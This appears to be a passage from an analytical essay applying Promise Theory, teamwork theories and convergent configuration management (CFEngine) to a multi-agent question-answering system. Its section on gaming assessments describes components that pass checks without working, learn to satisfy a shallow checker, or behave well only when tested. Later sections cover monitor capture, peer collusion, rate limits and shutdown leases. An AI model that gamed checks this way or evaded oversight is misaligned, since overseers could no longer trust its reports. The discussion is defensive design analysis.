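A group's members can make all these promises even if no member cares whether the whole succeeds. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers developed two accounts of teamwork that require more than these promises.

In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in both coordinate, but only the members of a convoy are driving somewhere together, because they have a "joint persistent goal". They mutually believe that they haven't yet reached the goal and that all of them want to. (A belief is mutual if everyone holds it, believes that the others hold it, and so on.) They stay committed until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that they can't achieve it, or that the reason for it no longer applies.

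So the first member to discover that the goal is finished or hopeless can stop pursuing it, but must then aim to make the others aware of this. Suppose the checker finds that the store contains nothing on the user's question, so no draft could pass. If it only keeps its promise to compare drafts with passages, it will reject one draft after another, whereas as a member of a team it would tell the reasoner to stop.

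Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus set out the other account, SharedPlans, in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). Roughly, a group has a complete shared plan when its members mutually believe in a way of doing the task, and each part has a person or subgroup that intends to do it. The members don't need to know the details of each other's parts, and they can start work with an incomplete plan. They also intend *that* their partners succeed, which explains why they help each other. If the retriever finds nothing, a reasoner that intends the search to succeed has a reason to suggest other search terms. In Promise Theory, nobody can expect this help unless the reasoner has promised it.

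The accounts differ most when a member silently drops the goal. Suppose the checker stops reading drafts and passes all of them.

In Promise Theory, the checker has broken its promise to compare drafts with passages, but it breaks no other promise by keeping quiet. The others will discover the failure only if they examine its work. For Cohen and Levesque, the silence is itself a failure, because a team member who gives up should aim to let the others know. For Grosz and Kraus, the group no longer has a complete plan, since nobody intends to do the checking. Once the others find out, their intention that the whole task succeed gives them a reason to find a replacement.

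Promise Theory can express the duty to tell the others as another conditional promise, in which the checker promises that if it stops checking, it will notify the front end. But the theory gives the designer no particular reason to include this promise. Cohen and Levesque derive the duty from what it means to be a team, which is an advantage of their account. Under either account, someone still has to write the code that sends the notice, and a component that has crashed can't send it.

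In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Milind Tambe describes encountering both problems with simulated helicopter pilots. In one run, a commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside while the others waited indefinitely for its message. A duty to tell the others would have prevented the first failure but not the second. Tambe's solution, a program called STEAM, drew on both accounts of teamwork and also had the pilots monitor whether their teammates could still perform their roles.

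Mutual belief is also difficult to establish between separate machines. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that agents can't gain common knowledge of a new fact by exchanging messages that may get lost. Acknowledgements don't solve the problem, because any of them may get lost too. Cohen and Levesque require only belief, so their agents can assume that a message arrived, but the assumption may be wrong. Promise Theory avoids this difficulty because each agent acts on the promises it knows about, and the agents never have to share a state of mind.

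For the same reason, Promise Theory covers wholes that the other two accounts leave out. A resistor has no beliefs about the other parts of a radio. A retriever rented from an outside company may have no information about the designer's purpose, yet it can still supply the passages that a supported answer needs. The designer of a system built from such parts can get the useful consequence of joint intentions, without the mutual belief, by asking each component to promise to give notice if it stops. If the checker doesn't reply for a minute, the front end could also treat that as a sign that it has stopped. Neither measure would detect a checker that keeps replying "passed" without reading the drafts.

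## How components check whether promises are kept

A checker that replies "passed" without reading anything looks the same to the front end as one that reads every draft and finds no fault. To tell them apart, an agent has to examine the drafts itself or send the checker a draft known to be bad. Even then, the result is only that agent's assessment, and another agent may reach a different one.

### How two observers can disagree

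*Promise Theory* defines an assessment as a function that returns "kept" or "not kept":

$$\alpha_A(\pi;\, t_i, t_f;\, I).$$

Here $A$ is the agent that judges, $\pi$ is the promise, $t_i$ and $t_f$ mark the start and end of the period the agent considers, and $I$ is the set of "impressions" it relies on. Impressions can be measurements, hearsay or inventions. Burgess adds that each agent schedules its assessments by its own clock.

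Suppose the reasoner drafts an answer about a refund policy. At 11:58 the checker compares the draft with the policy document and passes it. At noon the document's owner uploads a new version. At 12:05 the user follows the citation, can't find the claim, and concludes that the system broke its promise of a supported answer. The checker and the user both checked correctly, but they disagree because they read different versions of the document.

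Timing causes similar disputes. If the system promises an answer within 12 seconds, the front end may count from when the question arrives to when it sends the answer, while the user counts from pressing the key to seeing the text. On a slow connection, the front end might measure 11 seconds and the user 14.

Some disagreements remain even when the observers have the same information. In an example from Bergstra and Burgess, a menu promises a spicy pizza, and Alice finds it spicy while Bob doesn't. The designer can settle the refund dispute by storing a copy of the document with each answer, and the timing dispute by specifying where the clock starts. But if two people disagree about how closely a passage must match a claim to "support" it, they need a shared standard, or they could ask a third agent to decide, as Bergstra and Burgess suggest for comparing two clocks. The third agent's verdict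 is also an assessment, but the other two may have promised to accept it.

Some assessments are better than others. Bergstra and Burgess distinguish a belief, which an agent forms without direct observation, from an assessment based on at least partial evidence. A user who trusts today's answer because last week's answers were right has only a belief. Such beliefs are often reliable in familiar conditions. In the book's example, someone who has always seen a hammer fall will expect it to fall again, but will be wrong in outer space.

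Evidence also depends on what the other agent reveals. If the checker promises to return the sentence that supports each claim, not just the word "passed", the front end can look for that sentence in the passages. This is better evidence, but the checker still chooses which sentence to return.

### Whether finite sampling rules out determinism

An agent observes others by sampling them at intervals, so it may miss what happens in between. Burgess bases his argument about this on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequency higher than $B$, then samples less than $1/(2B)$ apart determine it completely.

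Suppose the retriever's workload rises and falls smoothly once a minute. To track these changes, the front end must sample the workload more often than once every 30 seconds. If it samples every 60 seconds, it gets the same reading each time, and the workload seems constant. If it samples every 50 seconds, the workload seems to rise and fall once every five minutes.

Burgess then considers a network of similar agents that all observe each other. Each would have to sample twice as fast as all the others, which is impossible. In a chain, Burgess says, each agent would have to be twice as fast as the one before it, so the tenth would have to run 512 times as fast as the first. He concludes in the April paper that a system of agents "can never be deterministic".

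This argument treats the speed at which an agent samples and the speed at which it signals as the same quantity. Let $s_i$ be the rate at which agent $i$ samples and $B_j$ the highest frequency in what agent $j$ signals. Every agent can follow every other if

$$s_i > 2B_j \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

If all the agents sample ten times a second and none signals faster than one cycle a second, the condition holds throughout the network. It fails only if agents signal about as fast as they sample, which they can promise not to do.

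Missing information is also different from randomness. The front end that samples every 50 seconds records the same misleading five-minute cycle every time, and anyone who knows both clocks can predict it. In his section heading, Burgess claims more cautiously that autonomous agents "appear" non-deterministic, which is easier to defend because an outsider seldom knows every agent's clock.

Also, the theorem is about reconstructing continuous signals, whereas software components mostly exchange separate messages. Engineers have several ways to stop a slow receiver from missing messages.

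A queue stores messages until the receiver is ready. If the checker can handle 20 drafts a minute and they arrive at an average of 15 a minute, it can read them all without being any faster. Standard queueing theory gives an average of 12 seconds from a draft's arrival to its verdict, if arrivals and checking times both vary at random. The queue prevents losses as long as it has room, but it doesn't guarantee when each verdict will come.

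Acknowledgements help when the connection loses messages. The reasoner numbers its drafts and resends each one until the checker acknowledges it, and the checker uses the numbers to discard duplicates. If the reasoner also waits for each acknowledgement before sending the next draft, it can't send drafts faster than the checker receives them. Burgess objects that error correction works only if the receiver already samples fast enough. This protocol meets that condition by slowing the sender. A lost message then only causes a delay, provided that the connection eventually works.

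Synchronous protocols go further by having components work in rounds, where each waits for all of a round's messages before taking its next step. If messages always arrive within a known time, no component fails, and each follows fixed rules, the starting state and the inputs determine everything that happens afterwards, so it is wrong to say that this never happens. Many processor chips work in much this way, with circuits that update together on the ticks of a common clock.

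Burgess could reply that such components have given up part of their autonomy by agreeing to follow one clock, and that the system is deterministic only while they keep that agreement. Both points are true, but in Promise Theory an agent can subordinate itself voluntarily and remain an agent. The conclusion should therefore be that autonomous components are unpredictable unless they make and keep promises to coordinate. A designer can then decide where predictability is worth the delay.

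### Trust as a saving on checks

The sampling theorem can't determine how often to test the checker, because faults seldom follow a regular wave pattern. Suppose the checker stops reading drafts for ten minutes each day, and the front end tests it with a bad draft once an hour. The chance that a test falls within those ten minutes is one in six. Testing every ten minutes would catch the fault every day, but would take six times as many tests.

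Burgess has a model for this trade-off, in which trust saves the work of checking. It has two parts. *Trustworthiness* is a stored quantity, like potential energy in physics, that sums up an agent's record and perhaps its reputation with others. It helps determine whether to deal with the agent at all. *Kinetic trust* concerns how often to check on the agent afterwards. Burgess relates the two by

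$$V_R - V_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 + \text{risk},$$

which gives

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2(V_R - V_S - \text{risk})}{\rho}}.$$

In the example, the front end is the receiver $R$ and the checker is the sender $S$. The front end assesses how well the checker keeps its promise ($V_S$) and compares this with its assessment of its own effort in accepting that promise ($V_R$). The checking rate is $v$, and $\rho$ is an "effective mass" that represents the front end's involvement. "Risk" is the shortfall that the front end chooses to tolerate.

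Let $V_R = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, with no accepted risk. If the front end gives the checker a trustworthiness of 0.5, then

$$v = \sqrt{2(1 - 0.5)} = 1,$$

and if it gives 0.9, then

$$v = \sqrt{2(1 - 0.9)} \approx 0.45.$$

The gap in trust has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size, but the checking rate has fallen by only slightly more than half. If $V_S$ is greater than $V_R$, the formula has no real solution, and Burgess takes this to mean no checking is needed.

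The front end also needs a way to update $V_S$. Burgess describes a running average that suits agents with little memory. Here, each new value might be 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest test result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Starting from 0.5, $V_S$ rises above 0.9 after 16 passes in a row. One failure then lowers it from about 0.91 to 0.82, and the formula raises the checking rate by about 40%.

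Accepting risk can break this process. With an accepted risk of 0.1, the checking rate falls to zero once $V_S$ reaches 0.9. The front end then stops testing, so a checker that later deteriorates keeps its good score indefinitely. A designer should therefore set a minimum checking rate that applies however high the score is.

### What the trust formula rests on

Once one accepts the equation for the gap in trust, the formula for $v$ follows by simple algebra. The equation itself is an analogy with mechanics. Burgess and Dunbar (2025), in *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*, go through the steps by which physicists show that the work done on a moving body equals the change in $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. They then rename potential energy "trustworthiness" and kinetic energy "attentiveness". (Robin Dunbar is an Oxford psychologist known for his claim that human groups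 tend to have certain typical sizes, such as 5, 15, 50 and 150.)

In mechanics, those steps rely on force being equal to mass times acceleration. Burgess and Dunbar don't show that checking has anything like inertia, so they haven't established that the effort it takes grows as the square of its rate. They appeal to dimensional analysis, which compares the units of different quantities, but this gives the square only if we already know that trust has the units of energy and that checking behaves like a speed. The exchange of potential for kinetic energy also depends on conservation of energy, and Burgess himself says that building conservation laws into the motion of agents is extremely difficult.

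The two versions of the model seem to give opposite relationships between trustworthiness and checking. In the paper with Dunbar, $v$ grows with the square root of trustworthiness, which, read literally, means that agents check trustworthy partners more. The April version uses the gap between two assessments, so agents check more as trustworthiness falls, which makes more sense.

The units are arbitrary too. A rate of 1 could mean one check a minute or one a month. If $V$ is a plain number between 0 and 1, $\rho$ must have units of time squared for $v$ to be a rate. Somebody has to measure $\rho$ before the formula can set a schedule. Until then, the formula gives only the ratio between two rates, and even that ratio depends on how the front end scores trustworthiness.

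There is a better argument for a square root, which needs no physics. Suppose the checker fails on average $\lambda$ times an hour, each hour of undetected failure costs $h$, and each test costs $c$. With $v$ evenly spaced tests an hour, a failure lasts on average $1/(2v)$ hours before a test finds it. If failures are rare compared with tests, the total cost per hour is about

$$cv + \frac{\lambda h}{2v},$$

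which is lowest when

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda h}{2c}}.$$

If the checker fails once every 100 hours, each hour of failure costs £20 and each test costs £1, the best rate is one test about every 3.2 hours. If it fails once every 500 hours, the best rate is one test about every 7.1 hours. When failures are a fifth as frequent, the best testing rate therefore falls by slightly more than half, as in Burgess's formula. But here the cost of testing is proportional to its rate, and every quantity is in units the designer can measure. This version also includes the harm a failure does, which can enter Burgess's formula only through the accepted risk or the vague "mass".

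### The test on Wikipedia editors

Burgess and Dunbar (2024) tested a related model on people in *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*. They analysed the edit histories of 827 randomly chosen Wikipedia pages, which involved just over 260,000 users. Editing comes in bursts, so they divided each history into episodes. A new episode began after a pause that lasted at least a day and was about ten times longer than the recent average gap between edits. They measured group size as the number of different usernames in an episode, and contention by counting how often users undid the previous edit or wrote combative words in their comments.

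The most common group size was about 4, and contention was greatest in groups of about 8. The subject made little difference. Pages on cabbages or mathematics were as contentious as pages on politics if they had existed long enough. Bots made more than 20% of the edits. Excluding them made the groups slightly smaller, which Burgess and Dunbar attribute to the bots' greater tolerance of contention.

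They explain these results by mistrust. One person changes a page, and others come to see what has changed. If they trusted the first person, they would have no need to look. As the group grows, so does the work of arguing, until people leave. The predicted share of groups with $N$ members is

$$\psi(N) = \frac{4}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\nu}\,e^{-\nu}}{\langle N\rangle}, \qquad \nu = \frac{2\beta(N-1)}{\langle N\rangle}.$$

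The square root represents people joining, and the exponential represents people leaving. $\langle N\rangle$ is the group size with the most contention, here 8, and $\beta$ is an adjustable number, set to 1 for the full data.

Burgess and Dunbar report a very close fit, and say that even small changes to the formula's shape would produce significant deviations from the data. But with these values the formula peaks at

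$$N = 1 + \frac{\langle N\rangle}{4\beta} = 3,$$

not 4. The predicted share at 4 is only about 5% lower than at 3, so the discrepancy is small. It does make the later paper's conclusion that work groups are "strictly limited in size to around four individuals" look too precise. That conclusion also goes beyond the data because the study counted editors and their disputes, not how good the resulting articles were. The adjustable number is another weakness. For human groups in general, Burgess and Dunbar use 0.875 in one place and 0.75 in another.

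Many processes in which people join quickly and drift away slowly would produce a curve with a fast rise and a long tail. Burgess and Dunbar chose not to fit standard distributions to the data, so it's unclear whether a model without mistrust would fit them as well. Despite its title, the study only observed editors, so it can't establish that mistrust caused them to come. Burgess and Dunbar caution that a statistical law need not explain individual cases, and that the data are evidence for only one phenomenon.

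The study is weak evidence for the formula for checking because it didn't measure checking. The edit history doesn't record when someone reads a change and approves of it, which is the work the model describes. Burgess and Dunbar acknowledge that they could not measure any of the model's work rates. The question-answering system also differs from a crowd of strangers, since its four components have fixed roles and can't leave when they disagree. A direct test would vary the checker's error rate and record how often other components choose to inspect its verdicts. Burgess accepts that nobody yet knows the limits on group size for machines.

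### Gaming the assessment

An agent uses its assessments to decide what to do next, so anyone who can influence those assessments can influence the agent. Burgess calls assessment "every agent's semantic vulnerability" and the chief area for manipulation. This is true almost by definition if "assessment" covers every judgement an agent makes about its inputs. The narrower claim that scores tend to attract manipulation is more useful to a designer.

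Suppose the designer compares two versions of the reasoner and keeps the one whose drafts the checker passes more often. The checker only looks for a citation mark beside each claim. The first version supports 90% of its drafts but sometimes omits a mark, and 88% pass. The second adds a mark to nearly everything but supports only 70% of its drafts, and 97% pass, so the designer keeps it. This can happen without either version planning to deceive, because the designer is selecting for passing the checker. Burgess makes the same point about simple agents, which may be unable to work out how to game a score but can acquire the skill through natural selection.

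A more capable component could exploit the trust formula. It could keep 16 easy promises, earn a score above 0.9 and then face fewer than half as many checks on a difficult question. It could also behave well only when it expects a test. For example, if the front end always sends its bad draft on the hour, or always sends the same one, a checker could learn to read only that draft.

The designer can make these tactics harder by testing at random times with drafts that look ordinary, and by keeping a separate score for difficult questions. Having a person compare a few answers with the full documents each week also helps. The person's judgement is another assessment, but a reasoner that has learned to satisfy the checker won't necessarily satisfy the person. But the incentive to use these tactics remains as long as some reward depends on the score. Burgess still thinks feedback is worthwhile,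 since a supplier that responds to it is more likely to keep its customers.

### Central policing and reports from peers

Burgess compares two ways to check whether promises are kept. One is to use specialised checkers. Societies usually have police and courts for this. Computer systems have monitoring programs and gatekeepers, though people still do most of the cleaning up. The other is for agents to report on each other.

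A central monitor applies one standard to every component, so its results are easy to compare. But its capacity is limited, so it tests each component less often as their number grows. If it can run 60 tests an hour, it can test each of four components 15 times an hour, but each of twenty only 3 times. It is also an attractive target, because anyone who deceives or controls it faces no other check.

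Peers often have better evidence than a central monitor. The reasoner already reads every passage from the retriever, so it can report irrelevant ones with little extra work, while a central monitor would first need access to them. However, having every agent watch every other takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs rises so quickly with the number of agents. Burgess notes that nothing limits how much energy a fast machine with a plentiful power supply may use to watch its neighbours.

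Several reports are better than one only if their errors differ. If three peers each misjudge a component 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of the time. As with two retrievers that share one store, the gain disappears if the peers are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes. Peers may also have reasons to misreport. If the checker reports on the reasoner and the reasoner on the checker, each can gain by praising the other, or retaliate against a bad report.

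Burgess thinks mutual reporting can work well where trust is already high. He warns that it may turn into bullying where agents regard the police as an adversary, and that a central authority may capture it. The risk of capture is hard to avoid because reports are useful only if some agent collects them and acts on them. In the example, that agent would be the front end or the designer, who would then hold much the same power as a central monitor. A reasonable compromise is for components to report what they see in their ordinary work, while a separate monitor tests a random sample of those reports.

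Under either arrangement, punishment may achieve little. A sanction is an imposition, and Burgess points out that agents often fail to comply because they are unable to. If a checker can read only the first 500 words of each passage, lowering its score won't make it read further. The report of its failure has to reach someone who can repair or replace the checker.

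## How a system is brought back to its intended state

Waiting for someone to repair the checker can take hours, and the same fault may return the next day. In Promise Theory, the main remedy for this kind of drift is for each component to keep correcting itself. Burgess advises designers to expect misunderstandings and broken promises from the start. His method is *convergence*, repeated correction that brings a system to a stated end state and then leaves it unchanged.

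### Operations that are safe to repeat

Suppose the files in the document store should be read-only, so that no component can alter them by accident. Setting a file's permission to read-only gives the same result whether the file was writable or already read-only, so repeating the operation changes nothing. Repeatedly adding one to a counter, however, takes it from 5 to 6 to 7 and never reaches a stable value, because no number satisfies $n = n + 1$.

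This matters when messages get lost. An administrator who sends a command and receives no confirmation can't tell whether the command or the confirmation was lost. Sending "set to read-only" again is harmless, but sending "add one" again may leave the counter one too high. Using "set the counter to 6" instead would avoid this problem.

Burgess expresses convergence in two equations. Let $|q\rangle$ be the state a machine starts in, $|q_\pi\rangle$ the state it has promised, and $\hat{\pi}$ the operation that keeps the promise. (The brackets come from quantum physics, but here they only label a state.) Then

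$$\hat{\pi}\,|q\rangle \mapsto |q_\pi\rangle, \qquad \hat{\pi}\,|q_\pi\rangle \mapsto |q_\pi\rangle.$$

The first equation makes the promised state an *attractor*, which the operation reaches from any starting state. The second makes it a *fixed point*, which the operation does not change. An operation can be safe to repeat without satisfying the first equation. For example, "Round the counter down to the nearest ten" turns 47 into 40 and keeps it at 40 when repeated, but it turns 53 into 50, so the result depends on the starting state.

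A convergent operation requires no diagnosis of what went wrong. It repairs a file's permissions in the same way whether an intruder or a careless colleague changed them. However, it erases evidence of the earlier state. Once every file is read-only, the permissions don't show which files used to be writable, so nobody can reverse the operation without a separate record.

### CFEngine

Burgess's configuration software, CFEngine, is the main working example. An administrator writes a policy that describes how files, programs and settings should be, and puts it on a server. At regular intervals, an agent on each machine fetches the policy, compares the machine with it, and repairs whatever differs.

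The agent checks and repairs the machine it runs on, so it can work without a network. If it can't reach the server, it applies the last policy it successfully received, according to CFEngine's documentation. According to the CFEngine 3 tutorial, almost all rival tools assume a reliable network and push changes down from a central machine.

In Promise Theory's terms, each machine accepts the policy. This acceptance doesn't mean much in practice, since the administrator who writes the policy often installs the agent too. CFEngine had been running for about eleven years when Burgess proposed Promise Theory, so its early success is evidence for convergence and not for the theory. The theory later influenced the software. *Program Promises* (Aredo, Burgess and Hagen, 2007) describes how CFEngine 3 turned promises into a computer language for writing policy.

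*A Tiny Overview of Cfengine* reported in 2005 that the software was running on "close to a million nodes around the world". The documentation also mentions reports of its use on trams, sales terminals and submarines. These figures and reports come from the software's maker. They support Burgess's claim that autonomous agents can maintain machines on a very large scale, but they don't show how often machines drifted, how quickly the agents repaired them, or whether another method would have done better.

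In *Why Order Matters*, Traugott and Brown (2002) considered CFEngine the best tool for convergence. They judged from their experience as administrators that convergence gives much lower maintenance costs and better reliability than letting machines drift. This is a professional opinion, not a measurement, but it is more credible because they were critics promoting a rival tool, ISconf.

### Whether the order of changes matters

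Traugott and Brown argue that convergence covers too little. A tool such as CFEngine examines only some files, so the rest may differ between machines. Nobody knows which of these files a future change will depend on, so a change that works on a test machine may fail on another. They prefer what they call *congruence*, in which every machine matches a complete description of its disk, apart from users' data. They argue that the cheapest way to achieve this is to make the same changes in the same order on every machine.

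Jeffrey D'Amelia and John Hart showed that the order of installing software packages on Red Hat Linux can matter even when the packages declare no dependence on each other. If two packages each include their own version of a shared library, and the one installed later overwrites the earlier version, two machines that install them in opposite orders end up with different libraries. A convergent tool that checks only whether both packages are present will find nothing to repair on either machine.

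Order matters even more when a tool changes itself. To upgrade CFEngine from version 1 to version 2, an administrator had to install a new program, create its keys, fetch a policy written for it, and update the schedule that starts it. If the schedule changed too early, CFEngine might not run. Repetition couldn't then correct the mistake, because the program that repeats the repairs wouldn't be running.

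Repetition helps when the order of operations affects only how quickly the system reaches its intended state. For example, let operation $I$ install the retriever's search program, and let $C$ write the program's settings file if the program is present. Each is safe to repeat. On an empty machine, running $I$ and then $C$ installs and configures the program in one pass. Running $C$ and then $I$ leaves the program without settings, but a second pass adds them and a third changes nothing.

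Suppose one operation makes the store read-only, while another makes it writable so that the retriever can attach notes. Each undoes the other on every pass, so the store never reaches a stable state.

*Dynamic Consistency Analysis for Convergent Operators* (2008) reports that a collection of convergent operations, applied repeatedly at random, can approximate a self-managing system under certain conditions. The read-only example shows why conditions are necessary. The operations must share at least one state that they all leave unchanged, and they must be able to reach it. The library example needs a further condition, because its operations share two such states and the order in which they run determines which one a machine reaches.

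Alva Couch, a computer scientist at Tufts University, worked on this problem with colleagues. Couch and Sun (2003), in *On the Algebraic Structure of Convergence*, challenged the usual idea that an action is convergent if it makes repairs only when necessary. They proposed a stronger definition that existing tools would have had to change to meet. Couch, Hart and colleagues (2003), in *Seeking Closure in an Open World*, divided a system into "closures", areas in which a command has a simple, documented effect that an administrator can rely on to last.

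In *A Theory of Closure Operators*, Couch and Chiarini let an operation accept more states than it can bring about itself. Suppose one operation always starts a web server with 4 parallel workers, and another raises the number to 10 when responses are slow. If the first accepts only 4, it will keep resetting the number to 4. If it accepts anything from 4 to 16, it will leave the number at 10, and neither operation will need to make further changes.

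Burgess replies more combatively in a set of slides, *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, where he lists "ordered sequential control" among the myths of system administration. He calls it fragile because it depends on the beginning instead of the end. If the third of fifty ordered changes fails, the remaining forty-seven may no longer be valid, whereas a convergent tool can continue from whatever state it finds. He also cites Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from working in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, extra workers can never make the job more than ten times faster.

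Burgess is right about recovery, and Traugott and Brown concede that convergent tools heal themselves better than purely ordered ones. When a congruent machine deviates from its description, they recommend rebuilding it. But Burgess's reply doesn't cover the library that the policy never mentioned. Traugott and Brown's claim that a fixed order costs least is poorly supported. They calculate that a company with 300 machines would recover its investment in less than eight months, but they compare ordered automation with manual work, not with convergence.

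An administrator can combine the two methods by building every machine in a tested order and then letting a convergent agent maintain it. Traugott and Brown count this as congruence if later changes don't interact. Some practitioners still find the argument for order persuasive. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, written some fifteen years after Traugott and Brown's paper, Kauhaus credits that paper with changing his career and explains his hosting company's move to NixOS, a version of Linux that builds a whole machine from a written description.

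Promise Theory can also express a necessary order of steps as a condition, as in "write the settings if the program is present". Leaving out a condition can destroy data. Traugott and Brown describe a colleague who wanted to empty a directory after disconnecting the source code that normally appeared in it. The disconnection failed, his pager interrupted him, and he then deleted everything, including code that had no backup. A convergent operation that promised "this directory is empty" would have deleted the code too, unless it included the condition "if the source code is disconnected".

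### Supported answers as an end state

The designer's purpose is that every answer be supported by a document, which can be written as a fixed point in a narrow sense. The checker compares each claim in a draft with the passages and deletes any claim without a match. A draft with twelve claims can lose at most twelve, so the deletions must eventually stop. Once every remaining claim has a match, another pass changes nothing, as long as the passages and the checker's judgement stay the same.

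However, an empty draft is also a fixed point, since it contains no unsupported claims. Deleting claims can also make a draft misleading. Suppose a draft says that customers can return goods within 30 days, except sale items. If the retriever missed the page about sale items, the checker removes the exception and leaves a supported answer that will cost some customers money.

The checker also has to decide how closely a passage must match a claim. In the June paper, Burgess says that any decision threshold is arbitrary, and that convergence to a stable end state is one of the few ways to decide without a threshold. Convergence works for a file permission, which is either read-only or not. When the end state is a supported answer, the threshold is part of its definition, so the checker still has to choose one.

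The designer could instead have the checker return bad drafts to the reasoner until one passes. This looks like convergence, but repetition is no longer safe. Suppose the checker rejects 95% of unsupported drafts, and a user asks something that no document answers. Every draft is then unsupported, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty drafts passes is

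$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

With a limit of three drafts, the chance is about 14%. The loop stops as soon as a draft passes, so each extra draft adds to the chance that the checker wrongly accepts one.

Couch and Chiarini's idea suggests a safer design. The front end accepts any answer that passes the check, and after two or three failed drafts it displays a notice that the system found no supported answer. Because the front end can always produce this notice, the system can reach an end state even when the reasoner fails, although the front end can still wrongly accept a draft.

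Many useful questions have no end state that someone could write down beforehand. If a manager asks whether to merge two refund policies, the store may support every fact in the answer but not the recommendation. Burgess says a longer prompt doesn't make a chatbot's response precisely predictable. His general advice is to keep agents and their languages as simple as possible, like factory work. Applying that advice to open-ended reasoning would remove much of its value.

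It is more practical to apply convergence to the things around the reasoning. Programs can keep the index complete, the citations pointing to real documents, and the reasoner's permissions and budget within limits. Some results can also be tested. Burgess calls generating code an elementary task because the outcome constrains it, and the code can at least be run against tests. A person still has to judge the recommendation itself, preferably with the reasoner's facts and advice set out separately.

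For large systems, Burgess expects designers to settle for a statistical balance. Suppose ten index entries an hour go out of date, and a repair program corrects 20% of the outdated entries each hour. The number of outdated entries settles where repairs match new faults, at

$$\frac{10}{0.2} = 50.$$

The total is stable, but fifty entries are wrong at any given time. This steady state can be good enough for a search index but unacceptable for a list of drug doses.

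### When the end state is wrong

Convergence works equally well towards a bad state. If the glossary defines "supported" badly, every component can converge perfectly while the answers mislead users. *Questions to ask Yourself*, a forum post, acknowledges a similar limit in Puppet (another configuration tool) and its competitors. They can bring a machine to the state the administrator asked for, but none of them can check whether that state will produce a working service.

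Repeated correction also makes a mistake harder to undo. Suppose a policy wrongly blocks the retriever from half the store. If a technician restores access by hand, the next check will block it again. Even after the administrator withdraws the policy, a machine that has lost contact with the server will keep enforcing it, which is a drawback of CFEngine's ability to work alone.

Barrett, Maglio and Kandogan studied system administrators at work and warned in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* that automation meant to manage complexity may make management harder. For example, an agent might silently reverse a technician's repair. It helps if the agent reports each repair and promises to pause when an authorised person asks. Administrators can also try a new policy on one machine and keep a copy of the old settings, since the convergent operation will not preserve them.

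### The claim about safety-critical goals

In April 2026, Burgess wrote that convergent fixed points "are the only plausible safeguard in safety critical goals". His reason is that logic works only in simple scenarios that designers can easily list. This is a reasonable argument against relying on logic alone, but it doesn't rule out every other safeguard.

Many safety devices fit Burgess's description. A fuse takes an overloaded circuit to the state "off", where it stays. But a microwave oven that can't start with its door open prevents a dangerous state instead of recovering from it. Denying the reasoner any tool for deleting documents does the same. Burgess also tells designers to provide redundant suppliers, which is another safeguard, and says that prevention is always preferable because mischief is hard to undo.

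Recovery may come too late to prevent harm. If an agent checks permissions every five minutes, a file that becomes public at a random moment stays public for two and a half minutes on average, which is long enough for someone to copy it. Making the file private again doesn't delete the copy. Likewise, correcting an answer about drug doses doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

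Some systems also have no safe state to rest in. An oven can safely be switched off, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Burgess compares governance to flying, and says that one must be ready for emergencies that require evasive action, as in a warplane.

Traugott and Brown suggest instead that congruence may be the only acceptable technique for life-critical systems, such as those that control spacecraft or affect medical experiments. Neither claim is based on a comparison of accident rates. A designer can take from Burgess the narrower advice to give a system a safe resting state wherever one exists, and a component that reliably returns to it.

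### Rate limits and programmed shutdown

Burgess fears that artificial agents that act faster than people can follow will override human intentions, and suggests that we may need to limit their speed. If an agent makes ten changes a second, and an operator needs one minute to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will make 600 changes in that minute. If it were limited to one change every ten seconds, it would make 6.

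An agent could promise to respect such a limit, but others would have to trust it to do so. In Promise Theory, every receiver controls what it accepts, which suggests that the receiver is a better place for the limit. The document store can promise to accept no more than six changes a minute, however many the reasoner sends.

A speed limit doesn't make any single change safer, and one command may be enough to delete the store. The limit can also delay repairs. If ten index entries go out of date each hour and only five repairs are allowed, the backlog keeps growing. Burgess says that mistrust drives rivals to respond faster and faster, so an organisation may be reluctant to slow its own agents for fear of losing an advantage. He thinks the safest remedy is to restore trust before deploying the agents, but admits that humanity hasn't managed this.

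His other proposal is programmed death, which he calls *apoptosis* after the way cells in the body destroy themselves. He wants it in the basic design of agent systems, but doesn't specify what should trigger it. One option is a lease, under which the reasoner stops after an hour unless the designer renews its permission to run. "Stopped" is then a fixed point, which the system reaches even if everyone forgets about the reasoner.

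An autonomous agent might not keep a promise to stop, so the lease is more dependable if it controls something the reasoner needs from others, such as a password for the language model that expires after an hour. Shutdown and self-repair can also undo each other, as the operations that made the store read-only and writable did. If another program has promised to keep all four components running, it will restart the reasoner each time the lease ends, unless it treats "stopped because the lease ended" as a proper state.

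### Convergence and active inference

In the June paper, Burgess compares convergence with two related theories from neuroscience. In *predictive coding*, the brain predicts what it will sense and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. In *active inference*, an organism can also act on the world to make its predictions come true. Both theories describe a process that reduces a mismatch until it settles, which reminds Burgess of CFEngine.

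The measure of mismatch is relative entropy, the same quantity $D$ that compares a system's results with the designer's target. Here it compares the organism's working estimate, $Q$, with the distribution that its model $M$ implies for the features of the world, $x$. The exact value is often too hard to calculate, so the theory uses an upper limit called the free energy, $F$:

$$D\big(Q(x)\,\|\,P(x \mid M)\big) = F + \log P(M) \;\le\; F.$$

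The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so $D$ can't exceed $F$, and reducing $F$ lowers the ceiling on the mismatch.

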